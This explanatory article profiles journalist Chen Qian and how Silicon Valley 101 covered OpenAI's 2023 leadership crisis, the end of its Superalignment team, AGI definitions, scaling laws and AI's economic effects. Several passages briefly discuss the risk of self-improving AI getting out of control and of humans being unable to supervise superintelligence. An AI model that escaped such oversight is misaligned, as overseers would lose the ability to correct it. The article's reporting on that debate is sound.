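# Chen Qian (陈茜) and Silicon Valley 101 on OpenAI, AGI and AI Safety

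## Who Chen Qian is and who speaks on Silicon Valley 101

Chen Qian (陈茜) is a technology journalist and a co-founder of Valley101, the company that produces Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101). This Chinese-language outlet has two parts, a podcast and a separate video channel. Both have given a good deal of time to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT: how it grew, why its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, and whether it is careful enough with a technology that some of its own founders fear. Chen is one of several people who speak in that coverage, and it is easy to credit Chen with things that a colleague, a guest or a headline writer said. (An AI researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the same name and is a different person.)

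### From CNBC to Valley101

CES, the annual technology fair in Las Vegas, listed Chen on its programme for a session about investing in AI. Its undated biography, the safest short account of Chen's career, describes Chen as a former television reporter for the American business channel CNBC who is now co-founder of Valley101 and has a master's degree in data journalism from Stanford.

The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts, has a longer profile, also undated. It adds a bachelor's degree from Syracuse University, further study at City University of Hong Kong and New York University, and reporting jobs at Phoenix TV, a Chinese-language broadcaster, and at Wall Street Multimedia. The profile also says that Chen worked in two languages at CNBC Asia and presented a financial segment there that reached more than 100 million viewers.

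The two biographies differ on whether Chen still works for CNBC. The Org's profile, written in the present tense, says Chen has worked for the channel "since 2019" as a financial reporter and moderator, writing articles and hosting its East Tech West sessions in Davos and Asia. CES lists CNBC as a past job. CES is probably more reliable, since organisers write a speaker's biography for a particular event, while a profile page can go years without an update. It is unclear when Chen left. The Org also gives Chen the title of chief operating officer at Valley101. CES lists only "co-founder", so the operating title is best read as one Chen held at some unknown date.

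### Two shows under one name

The podcast began on 10 February 2020. By late May 2026 Silicon Valley 101's *Episode Archive* listed 247 episodes, a little over three a month. The newest numbered episode was 238, so a few must be unnumbered. At first the show was hardly about AI, and its subjects in the spring of 2020 included negative oil prices, legal cannabis growing, the short-video company Quibi and American universities that were close to shutting down. It first covered OpenAI on 24 July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, in an episode on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. The episode's blurb predicted that the technology would have a deep effect on the next five to ten years or longer.

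Recent episodes are usually long conversations with people who know the industry. On 12 June 2026, for example, a former SpaceX executive and a rocket enthusiast spent an hour and a half discussing whether SpaceX's plan to put data centres in orbit makes economic sense. The show notes on Apple Podcasts include a time-stamped outline, a glossary and a correction, prompted by a listener, that the Starship rocket burns liquid methane, not kerosene as the producers had first written. Such notes help readers check what a guest said about OpenAI, though an outline line such as "the technology is mature" is somebody's summary of a longer answer.

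The video channel makes explainers and documentaries, according to The Org. In April 2023 it published a history of OpenAI, with a title about clashing capital and the idealism of technology magnates. It also films long interviews, which it calls video podcasts. These are easy to confuse with the audio podcast, which also appears separately on YouTube and on Bilibili, the Chinese video site, under the name 硅谷101播客 ("Silicon Valley 101 Podcast"). Someone who says they saw something "on Silicon Valley 101" may mean either show.

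### Who is talking

The speaker on the podcast is most often Hongjun (泓君). The notes to the episodes of 25 May and 12 June 2026 credit Hongjun as founder of Silicon Valley 101, host and producer. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, reproduces the show's description of itself as an in-depth interview programme started by Hongjun, a media professional. So the two credits are consistent, since Hongjun is the founder of the show and Chen is a co-founder of the company.

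Silicon Valley 101 has other hosts too. The outlet's host page for Liu Yiming (刘一鸣), a contributing researcher, lists four episodes that Liu co-hosted between November 2025 and March 2026, on robot investment, an AI agent called Clawdbot, the software industry and Chinese batteries. Pod Engine lists Liu as a host as early as April 2025, which, if correct, means the official list is incomplete. But Pod Engine's summaries should be treated with some caution, because one names He Bi as both host and guest of the same episode. A remark by "the host" of Silicon Valley 101 therefore can't be attributed to Chen without checking the episode.

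Silicon Valley 101 tagged its 22 November 2023 episode on the OpenAI crisis with the names of Chen, Zhou Hengxing (周恒星) and Tao Fangbo (陶芳波). It also tagged Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, who were discussed in the episode but did not take part. The tags therefore link Chen to the episode but don't show who said what.

The evidence is firmer for the videos. In June 2026 the channel released the second part of a series on "neolabs", its word for a new generation of AI laboratories. Chen interviewed Tian Yuandong (田渊栋), a former research director at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. It was their second conversation in about six months. NetEase (网易), a Chinese web portal, carries a text version titled *46.5亿估值的RSI新旅途、AI自进化、职场“蒸馏”与当代生存法则* (2026), with a note that it was adapted from the video. Its wording may therefore be tidier than what the two said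 on camera.

CES lists more than 3 million subscribers for the podcast and the video channel combined, without a date or a breakdown by show or platform. The total probably counts some people twice, because the podcast is available on eight audio services and a listener can follow it on one of them and also watch on YouTube. In mid-June 2026, the podcast ranked seventh on an Apple Podcasts list of technology shows, which covers one country's store and doesn't include listener numbers. Neither figure is evidence that the outlet changed anyone's mind about OpenAI or AI safety.

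### Four kinds of statement

The Tian interview includes every kind of voice, which makes it useful for learning to tell them apart. Tian had just announced a move to Recursive Superintelligence (RSI), a company that eight researchers founded in early 2026. It raised $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation without a product. The company is betting on recursive self-improvement, in which researchers use AI to improve some of the steps in building AI, then use the stronger system to do the same again.

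Chen's own judgments are few and minor. Chen says it is "very rare" for a company to have eight co-founders, as RSI does, and calls the size of the funding round striking. Anyone can quote these remarks as Chen's, but neither is a position on whether self-improving AI is safe.

A second kind of statement is Chen's report of what somebody else thinks, which can look like Chen's own view when quoted out of context. Midway through the interview, Chen repeats Tian's argument that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, must be solved whether or not the industry's method of building ever larger models works. If the method succeeds, people need to make sure that a superintelligence will do no harm, and if it fails, they need to understand why the model broke down. Chen introduces the argument with "you also mentioned before" and uses it to ask whether interpretability gets harder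 once an AI can rewrite its own code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

Other statements come from a guest or a co-host. The longer text, *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), reprinted on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), includes Tian's reply. Tian says interpretability matters more than before because people who understand a model's inner workings can roughly judge what threats it may pose. Tian says it also saves computing power, since researchers could tell during training whether a model is heading the right way, without waiting for thousands of chips to finish the job. Tian has a company to promote, and safe superintelligence is part of its pitch, which is a reason to attribute the argument to Tian but not to dismiss it.

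The last kind is editorial text: titles, introductions and episode descriptions. NetEase's version opens with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asking leading laboratories to prepare a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down when AI starts to speed up its own improvement. According to the version that Huxiu took from the outlet's WeChat account, Anthropic has called for a worldwide pause in AI development. Preparing a way to slow down is different from pausing, and a reader who saw only Huxiu's introduction would think Anthropic had asked for something much more drastic. Chen's questions are the same in both versions, but the headlines differ. NetEase's is about RSI's valuation, AI that evolves itself and survival at work, while Huxiu's is about how people should find meaning in the age of AI.

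Titles can also make stronger claims than their own descriptions. In the title of its podcast episode of 30 October 2025, on the trillion-dollar age of AI data centres, Silicon Valley 101 said that American GDP growth "depends entirely" on them. The description makes the milder claim that a handful of technology companies and financial giants have a disproportionate and decisive effect on the American economy. Similarly, the title of the November 2023 episode refers to a struggle between "two Silicon Valley forces" and calls Sutskever the "Swordholder" (执剑人), after the character in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels who alone controls humanity's deterrent. It is unclear from the title alone whether Chen, another speaker or an editor thought of the label.

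Chen asks Tian where the line is between an AI that produces ideas beyond human expectation and an AI that is out of control, and how RSI plans to avoid crossing it. The question shows that Chen knows the safety debate well enough to press a founder on it, but not that Chen expects a loss of control. The choice of guest does not show this either, since a journalist who covers the newest laboratories will interview their founders whatever the journalist thinks of the project.

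When Chen interviews Tian, it is fairly typical for a question to include both Chen's own claims and points Tian has made. For example, before asking whether RSI wants to automate research, Chen says that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, people usually design the models, collect the data and do the labelling and alignment. This description is Chen's own, and readers can check it. Chen then adds Tian's earlier point that people may be the bottleneck. Short clips from such conversations easily mislead because viewers may not know who made which claim.

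### Other Chinese-language accounts of the same events

Chinese speakers can also follow this story elsewhere. On the video channel 最佳拍档 ("Best Partners"), a presenter narrates scripted explainers, many of them based on English-language talks, papers and interviews. On 老范讲故事 ("Lao Fan Tells Stories"), one commentator talks through the technology news. Opinions are easier to attribute on a one-presenter show, because an opinion with no name attached is normally the presenter's. Silicon Valley 101 relies far more on conversation, so there are more speakers to tell apart.

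In exchange, it gets access. The guest on *AI Explosion*, its episode on OpenAI's early years, is Jin Fang, who worked at the company in that period. She describes the founding members' varied research interests and her own project, Universe, an attempt to build an agent that could play any game with a mouse and keyboard. Her account is first-hand, though former employees usually remember their own part of a company best. By contrast, when the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn covered OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September 2026, *OpenAI总裁*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), summarized an interview he had given to the American newsletter Stratechery. The summary is detailed and useful, but Stratechery asked the questions. Access also has a drawback, because guests who are founders or investors have something to sell, and a long, friendly interview gives them plenty of room to do it.

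### The words they argue with

Four terms come up constantly in this coverage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but the term is used loosely. In its reporting on the 2023 crisis, the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW said OpenAI used AGI to mean AI systems more intelligent than humans, a much higher bar, and treated "superintelligence" as another name for the same thing. In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that the AGI era had "in a certain sense" already begun, and that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold with its previous model, its new one (Astra) or the next. When a speaker on Silicon Valley 101 says AGI is near or here, it helps to check which meaning they have in mind.

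Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. DW quoted a summer 2023 blog post in which Sutskever explained why people worry about it. He wrote that there was no way to steer or control a potential superintelligence, and that humans would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Accounts of the OpenAI crisis often present the two as opponents. Without using either label, DW contrasted people like Altman, who want to release new versions to the public because they think only wide use tests and refines them properly, with people who want thorough laboratory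 tests before any release. This divide does not match the labels exactly. Many people who want more testing are not effective altruists, and a company may release quickly just because its competitors do.

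## How Silicon Valley 101 explained OpenAI's leadership crisis and safety dispute

Silicon Valley 101 released episode 131, its main account of the OpenAI crisis, on 22 November 2023, five days after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The title describes the story as told "from start to finish", though some of the best evidence took another two years to come out. According to its one-sentence description, the episode takes the perspective of Ilya Sutskever, whom people saw as the most important figure in the turmoil, and examines the conflicts that had been building up inside OpenAI.

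Neither the tags nor the description shows which ideas were Chen's. Zhou Hengxing, another of the three people tagged, had unusually good access to Altman's side of the dispute. According to Zhou's interview in *Conversation with a Chinese journalist* (2026), an English translation of a Chinese podcast, Zhou had met Altman in 2014 and interviewed him again three days before his dismissal. Zhou later wrote a biography of Altman, who gave copies to several Chinese entrepreneurs.

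The video channel published its history of OpenAI in April 2023, seven months before the crisis, so the video could not explain it. Sichuan University Library (2025) lists the video as a reference for its own material on AI and credits the outlet rather than Chen.

### Five days and six directors

Shi Xin (世昕), writing in 2023 for the Chinese media site 刺猬公社, reconstructed the dismissal hour by hour. On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Altman was talking about AI with a group of artists in an Oakland warehouse when Sutskever texted, asking him to join a video call at noon the next day. Four other directors were on the call. Sutskever told Altman that the board had voted 4 to 2 to remove him. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, at a meeting he did not know about. That afternoon OpenAI announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board and that this had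 hindered its work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

By Monday Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's action, and had signed a letter in which most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Cai Shumin, Ma Yunfei and Qin Mingwei (2023) counted four chief executives in five days in *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("The ideals and reality behind the OpenAI turmoil"), published in the newspaper International Finance News. They attributed Altman's return to Microsoft's mediation and pressure from the staff.

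The vote is worth working through, because both of the episode's main ideas depend on it. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. A majority of six is four. There are fifteen ways to pick four people out of six, but only one of them leaves out both Altman and Brockman. So if those two were against the dismissal, it needed every one of the other four, and any of them could have stopped it by refusing. Sutskever's vote was decisive, and so were Toner's, McCauley's and D'Angelo's. (The "2" in Shi Xin's count is probably notional, since Brockman can hardly have voted at a meeting he knew nothing about.)

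### Which two forces?

The episode's title refers to a contest between "two Silicon Valley forces" without naming them. They are most likely the two camps described in much of that week's press, people who feared AI and people who wanted to press ahead with developing it. In this version, which Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributes to the media, Altman leans accelerationist, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley are close to effective altruism, and the accelerationists won when Altman returned.

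A report that the brokerage Futu reposted on its news site gave Chinese readers a slightly different pairing, of effective altruists against people who believe in the laws of the market. That seems more accurate, since a manager can want a quick release simply because customers will pay for it.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders disagreed about speed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought that Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's reporting strongly supported this explanation of the crisis, in which one side wanted quick commercial releases and the other wanted safety research and a cautious approach to AGI. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both EA and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That goes too far for the EA side, because removing a very successful chief executive is not one of the industry's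 usual impulses. But it is a fair warning against explaining a boardroom vote by its members' philosophies.

The two-forces account also doesn't explain all four votes needed to dismiss Altman. Truthdig's version puts only three directors on the EA side, and the report on Futu raises the question of whether three of the four were effective altruists. D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, must have had some other reason. The board's published reason was that it did not think Altman was being candid with it, and directors can hold that view whatever they think about the risk of superintelligence.

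Later evidence has made this complaint look much more important than it did in November 2023. Sutskever testified for nearly ten hours in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a 52-page memo of his became part of the case. According to TMTPost's *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, he accused Altman of a "persistent pattern of lying". Andrew Marantz and Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker, quoted in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that people on a tense call after the dismissal remembered Altman saying "I can't change my personality" when the conversation turned to a pattern of deception. Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the exchange, and attributed the criticism to having been too much of a conflict avoider. Zhou, who is on friendly terms with Altman, also says he promises his subordinates too much, which causes friction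 among them. Sutskever's accusations are still one participant's account, but they are hard to dismiss as the fears of an AI pessimist.

TMTPost's conclusion that the crisis "wasn't ideology" but a failure of governance is also too neat. The same article reports that the board seriously discussed merging with Anthropic and making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Anthropic is the rival that former OpenAI staff founded with a strong emphasis on safety. If the directors only wanted an honest manager, they had many other people to choose from. The complaint about candour probably explains why four directors were willing to act, and their concern about safety probably explains why they thought the matter so serious and looked to Anthropic for a replacement.

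In 2026 Zhou was still using the two labels. In the summary of the interview, e/acc is at the forefront and effective altruists are "fading from power". That may be true of OpenAI's board, but it describes the industry poorly, even by Zhou's own account, in which OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic in coding. Anthropic is now one of the strongest AI companies in the world, and it is run by the man the board considered as Altman's replacement. Zhou gave the interview three years after episode 131, so it doesn't establish what Zhou, let alone Chen, meant by "two forces" in 2023.

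### Sutskever as the Swordholder

"Swordholder" carries a lot of meaning for Chinese listeners who know Liu Cixin's novels. In the second, *The Dark Forest*, an alien civilisation called Trisolaris is on its way to conquer Earth. Humanity can't win a war against it, but Luo Ji finds a way to deter it. The galaxy is full of civilisations that destroy any other whose position they learn. If Luo broadcasts the position of Trisolaris, one of them will destroy it, and Earth will be destroyed too, because the broadcast also reveals where humanity lives. The invaders stop, and from then on one person, the Swordholder, controls the switch that would send the broadcast.

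This kind of deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the Swordholder would use the switch. In the third book, *Death's End*, Luo passes the switch to Cheng Xin, whom the Trisolarans judge too kind to use it. They attack within minutes, and Cheng doesn't press it.

Some of this fits Sutskever well. He had warned only months earlier that people had no way to control a superintelligence, and he sat on a board that could, in theory, stop the company from building one. Using that power nearly wrecked OpenAI, which resembles a weapon that harms both sides. The reversal fits too, though it makes him more like Cheng than Luo, since in the end he would not accept the destruction. (He need not have changed his mind about Altman. It is enough that he did not want the company to fall apart.)

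But the comparison fails on the main point, because the Swordholder acts alone and Sutskever needed three other directors. He also didn't deter anybody. A deterrent has to be known in advance, and Altman learned of the vote after it had happened. It would have been deterrence if the directors had told him months earlier that they would dismiss him unless he changed his conduct.

The staff come much closer to Liu's idea, and in the novel's terms they held the sword that week. They announced a threat that would have ruined their own company if carried out. People believed them because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and they never had to follow through.

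The milder claim in the episode's description, that people saw Sutskever as the most important figure in the affair, has held up better than the label. His vote counted no more than D'Angelo's, but he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, and according to TMTPost, his memo set out the core of the case against Altman. The three outside directors could hardly have built that case without someone inside the company.

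### Could Wikipedia be a model for OpenAI?

In episode 134, on 17 December 2023, the podcast moved from the people in OpenAI's crisis to the company's structure. The episode's tags name Zhou Zainan (周载南) and Zhang Lu (张璐), but not Chen. In its summary, Silicon Valley 101 presented Wikipedia's governance as one possible model for electing directors more openly, and said that three nonprofit projects, Wikipedia, Linux and Mozilla, had each competed directly with Microsoft.

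OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit board controlled the whole organization, including the business that sold ChatGPT, and investors had no vote. Cai and colleagues quote OpenAI's own statement that Microsoft, despite investing billions, had "no board seat and no control". They also say that Microsoft held 49 percent of OpenAI, which is misleading because Microsoft had a right to a large share of the profits, not ordinary shares. The board could therefore legally dismiss Altman without asking anyone, but it could not make the staff or Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, go along with the decision.

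The Wikipedia idea addresses a real weakness. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and answered to nobody outside the board, while Wikipedia's volunteer editors elect some of its foundation's trustees. It is less clear who would vote at OpenAI. If the people who do the work voted, as at Wikipedia, the voters would be employees, and in November 2023 more than 700 of about 770 wanted Altman back. An election would have produced the same outcome with less turmoil, and probably a board less willing to restrain the company next time. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, employees also had a large financial stake in OpenAI's valuation. Users could vote instead, but many would presumably vote for better products.

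The fights with Microsoft are an even weaker guide. Wikipedia outlasted Microsoft's encyclopedia, Encarta. Linux took over much of the server market from Windows, and Mozilla's Firefox browser competed with Internet Explorer. Microsoft was the competitor in all three cases, but it was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power, so the nonprofit was trying to govern a company that could not run without Microsoft.

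The comparison fails mainly because of money. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and donations cover the servers and a modest staff. Many companies pay their own engineers to improve Linux because they all use it. Neither method pays for a frontier AI model, which needs billions of dollars in chips before it earns anything. Mozilla is the closest match because its nonprofit foundation owns a company that makes the browser, and most of the income has come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine. Mozilla's example suggests that a nonprofit can own a business and still depend heavily on a big company for income.

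OpenAI has since moved further away from the Wikipedia model. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations in 2015 and became a hybrid with a cap on investors' profits in 2019, and after the crisis its new board said the mission would require far more capital. In February 2025, Musk offered to buy out the nonprofit's interest for close to $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui said in *Elon tries to crash OpenAI's party* (2025) that most people saw the bid as a strategic move to keep OpenAI from getting the nonprofit's stake cheaply.

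OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had completed its reorganisation. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board and received about 26 percent of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27 percent. The nonprofit still formally controls the company, but Microsoft and other investors now own ordinary shares with no cap on their profits.

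According to Zhou, the court dismissed Musk's lawsuit because he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether any of this betrayed OpenAI's original mission. Zhou thinks Musk's real aim was to delay OpenAI's stock market listing by exposing embarrassing information about the company, and that this worked.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The tone had changed by episode 153, on 4 June 2024. Its title describes Altman as suffering a backlash from too much marketing and OpenAI as in a "deeper crisis". The guest was Luo Yihang (骆轶航), whom Silicon Valley 101's guest page identifies as founder and chief executive of 硅星人, a Chinese technology media company. The description cites two pieces of bad news, the end of the Superalignment team and the removal of a rule against "military and warfare" uses, and includes the question of how many more landmines lie ahead. The tags do not include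 Chen's name.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date. If OpenAI's total compute then grew tenfold over the four years, the same amount would be only 2 percent of it. Sichuan University Library's timeline overstates the pledge, as many people did, by describing it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

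The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his central complaint in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. A few days after a message that said only "I resigned", Leike had posted a long public thread, which Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* also drew on.

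OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* reports that the company folded the team's work into its general safety research, and that Altman and Brockman published a long statement, which The Decoder found vague. The merger removed a group with its own leaders and a public claim on a known amount of compute, which made it much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Merging teams can still be sensible, since safety researchers who work apart from the people building the models may have little influence on them.

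The episode's marketing theme is therefore useful for understanding the compute pledge, which was itself a kind of advertisement. The pledge signaled to worried researchers and governments that OpenAI took the danger seriously, and announcing it required little of OpenAI at the time. Leike's complaint, however, was about priorities rather than advertising, and a company can neglect safety without exaggerating anything.

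The description correctly says that OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024, but it leaves out an important limit, the ban OpenAI kept on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The change therefore opened the way to defence customers without permitting every military use. Listeners who took the deletion as a sign of where the company was heading were right, since at the end of that year OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defending against drones.

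In June 2024, about two weeks after the episode, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that intends to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing else until it does. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* noted that little was known about the company at first, including who was funding it. According to Sichuan University Library's timeline, SSI had ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 the valuation was $32 billion.

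SSI is probably the best test of whether Sutskever's disagreement with OpenAI was about safety as well as about Altman. Instead of retiring or joining a university, he built a company around the goal he thought OpenAI was neglecting. But SSI still faces the problem behind episode 134, because it also needs expensive computers and investors to pay for them, and those investors will presumably want a return eventually. SSI has no product to sell, which protects it from pressure to release one early only while its investors are patient.

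The departures from OpenAI that had raised concern in episode 153 continued. The library's timeline lists John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work and left for Anthropic in August 2024; Murati and two research leaders, who left on a single day in September; the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who left in October; and Lilian Weng, who led a safety team and left in November. On the day Murati left, Altman announced the head of a new mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team too in 2026 and moved its seven members to other jobs. The team's task was to promote the company's mission, whereas the Superalignment team had worked on how to control a superintelligence.

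Silicon Valley 101 was right that OpenAI would keep losing people who worked on safety, but the turmoil did not put off customers or investors. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion by April 2025, less than a year after the episode described it as in a deep crisis.

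## How Silicon Valley 101 explains AGI, computing power and US–China competition

Chen's clearest public contribution on these subjects is the June 2026 interview with Tian Yuandong, which covered self-improving AI and the point at which it might get out of control. Most of Silicon Valley 101's work on AGI, Nvidia and data centres is on the podcast, and its main episodes on these topics from 2024 and 2025 are not tagged with Chen's name. The Chen tagged in the February 2025 episode on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, is Chen Yubei (陈羽北), not Chen Qian.

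### What AGI means from one episode to the next

The episode on OpenAI's early years presents AGI as a research goal. *AI Explosion*, an English summary of the episode, connects Universe, Jin Fang's game-playing project, with OpenAI's wider aim of building a general AI agent. Researchers can test for this by giving the agent a game it has never seen and checking whether it can play it. But an agent could master every game and still be unable to draft a contract, so this is a much lower bar than doing most intellectual work. The summary doesn't mention any danger from such an agent.

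Tian first appeared on the podcast on 28 March 2024, in episode 145. Silicon Valley 101 gave it a title about "humanity's AGI ambition" and the world changed by the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. According to the more modest description, all of Tian's research addresses one question, how neural networks work. The podcast again presented AGI as something researchers hope to reach, without giving a date or naming a product, and neither the title nor the description mentions risk. In 2026 Tian told Chen that studying the same question helps with safety, because people who understand a model can judge what threats it poses.

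By July 2025, Silicon Valley 101 was presenting AGI more as a moment in time. The title of episode 201 refers to an "AGI turning point", and also mentions OpenAI's challenge to general-purpose agents and the question of where reinforcement learning experts work. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. It suits agents because a piece of code or a restaurant booking usually either works or doesn't. According to its description, the episode includes a hands-on review of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had launched eight days earlier. ChatGPT Agent resembled Jin's old project, which also operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The description also mentions a discussion of the technical challenges before a "superintelligence moment". Neither the title nor the description gives a year for these moments, and "AGI" and "superintelligence" seem almost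 interchangeable in them.

The challenges in that description are technical. Yet when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it turned on its strongest safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution. The speakers may well have discussed this, because a 79-minute conversation covers far more than its description. The description shows only what the outlet thought would attract listeners, which that summer was mostly business. The previous episode was about which agent companies deserve investment, and one in September was about how their founders can survive the high cost of running models.

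### Scaling laws

The case for buying ever more compute depends on scaling laws, regular patterns in how a model improves as it grows. A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes them as predictions that answer questions such as "if I double my compute, how will the model behave?" Researchers train several small models, plot the results and extend the curve to a model they have not built.

In a simple version, a language model's error in predicting text is proportional to C^−a, where C is the compute used in training and a is a small number that researchers measure. If a is 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the error by about 3 percent, multiplying it by ten cuts the error by about 11 percent, and multiplying it by a hundred cuts the error by about 21 percent. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further cut of about 11 percent takes ten times as much compute as the last, which is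 why laboratories plan their data centres years ahead. The curve doesn't predict when a model will be able to do most intellectual work, so a claim about an "AGI turning point" needs a further argument about what a given error means in practice.

### If cheap models need more chips, why did Nvidia fall?

DeepSeek seemed to upset this arithmetic in January 2025, when it released R1, a cheap model that could reason at length and that anyone could download. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* reports that shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12 percent.

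In its description of episode 179, released on 5 February, Silicon Valley 101 said that open models like DeepSeek's would set off a boom in AI start-ups and so raise demand for GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells. It asked why, then, Nvidia's share price had fallen.

Whether demand for compute rises, as the puzzle assumes, depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a task takes 10 units of compute and customers run 100 tasks a day, for a total of 1,000 units. If a better model cuts the compute per task to 1 unit and customers now run 500 tasks, total demand halves to 500 units, even though use has grown fivefold. At 1,000 tasks demand is unchanged, and at 2,000 it doubles. In this example, cheaper AI helps Nvidia's sales only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists call such a rise in total demand the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth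 century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said investors had reacted as though nobody would need to do any more computing. In remarks reported by Quartz, he said the truth was "exactly the opposite", because reasoning is "fairly compute intensive". In the example, if the new model writes five times as much text to reason its way to an answer, the compute per task falls only from 10 units to 5, so use only has to double to keep total compute the same. Huang made the argument in an interview for an Nvidia partner, according to Nolan (2025), in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*, and he had an obvious interest in defending Nvidia's share price. But some investment banks agreed. Cantor Fitzgerald, which Song quoted in *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into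 a tailspin*, called the release of DeepSeek's earlier model V3 "very bullish" for computing demand.

The fall in Nvidia's share price could still have been rational. The price reflected what investors expected over many years and already assumed enormous growth, so a modest rise in the chance that use would grow only fivefold was enough to bring it down. Use also takes time to grow, while the saving in compute comes at once. Understanding AI doubts that DeepSeek caused the fall, partly because DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips. That is weak evidence, since it shows that DeepSeek needed Nvidia but not how many chips its customers would need. The week's delay between the release and the sell-off is harder to explain, though DeepSeek's app had become far more popular by then.

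Song's article more convincingly suggests that the biggest losers might be companies with closed models, such as OpenAI. DeepSeek gives away something close to what OpenAI sells, and both companies need chips.

The podcast returned to Nvidia in late March 2026, when Hongjun recorded an episode at GTC, the company's annual conference, with an investor and three founders of AI companies. The notes to Silicon Valley 101's *1万亿收入预期背后* (2026) ("Behind the expectation of $1 trillion in revenue") give Huang's forecast of $1 trillion in orders for two generations of chips by the end of 2027. According to the notes, the newer generation, Vera Rubin, is ten times as efficient as the last at inference, the work of running a model after training. So Nvidia expected customers to buy more even as its chips became more efficient. The forecast comes from the seller and includes chips for training, but it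 fits the premise of episode 179 much better than it fits the investors' fear.

### Does American growth depend entirely on data centres?

The title of Episode 212, from October 2025, makes the outlet's boldest economic claim, that US GDP growth "depends entirely" on AI data centres. Such statements that autumn were based on figures from a Harvard economist, which the columnist Chen Jing (陈经) gave Chinese readers in *算力难变现,美国AI陷入困境* ("Computing power is hard to turn into money, and American AI is in trouble"). The American economy grew at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, but only 0.1 percent outside data centres and information processing. Those sectors, a small part of the economy, therefore accounted for about 94 percent of the growth.

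The economist was Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, calculated that the boom had made GDP only about 0.5 percentage points larger by the second quarter of 2025. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

The first is a share of growth in one period, and it depends heavily on how the rest of the economy is doing. Suppose GDP is 1,000 and grows by 8 in half a year, with data centres accounting for 7.5 of the 8. They are responsible for 94 percent of the growth but have added less than 1 percent to GDP. If everything else recovers in the next half-year and adds 12, while data centres add another 7.5, their share falls to 38 percent. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* that data centres had contributed more to growth than shopping had. Americans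 still spend far more on shopping, but that spending wasn't growing much.

The effect looks more modest over a longer period. The Economist's *How America’s AI boom drives growth* attributed about a sixth of the 2 percent growth over the previous year, or a third of a percentage point, to computing equipment and data centres.

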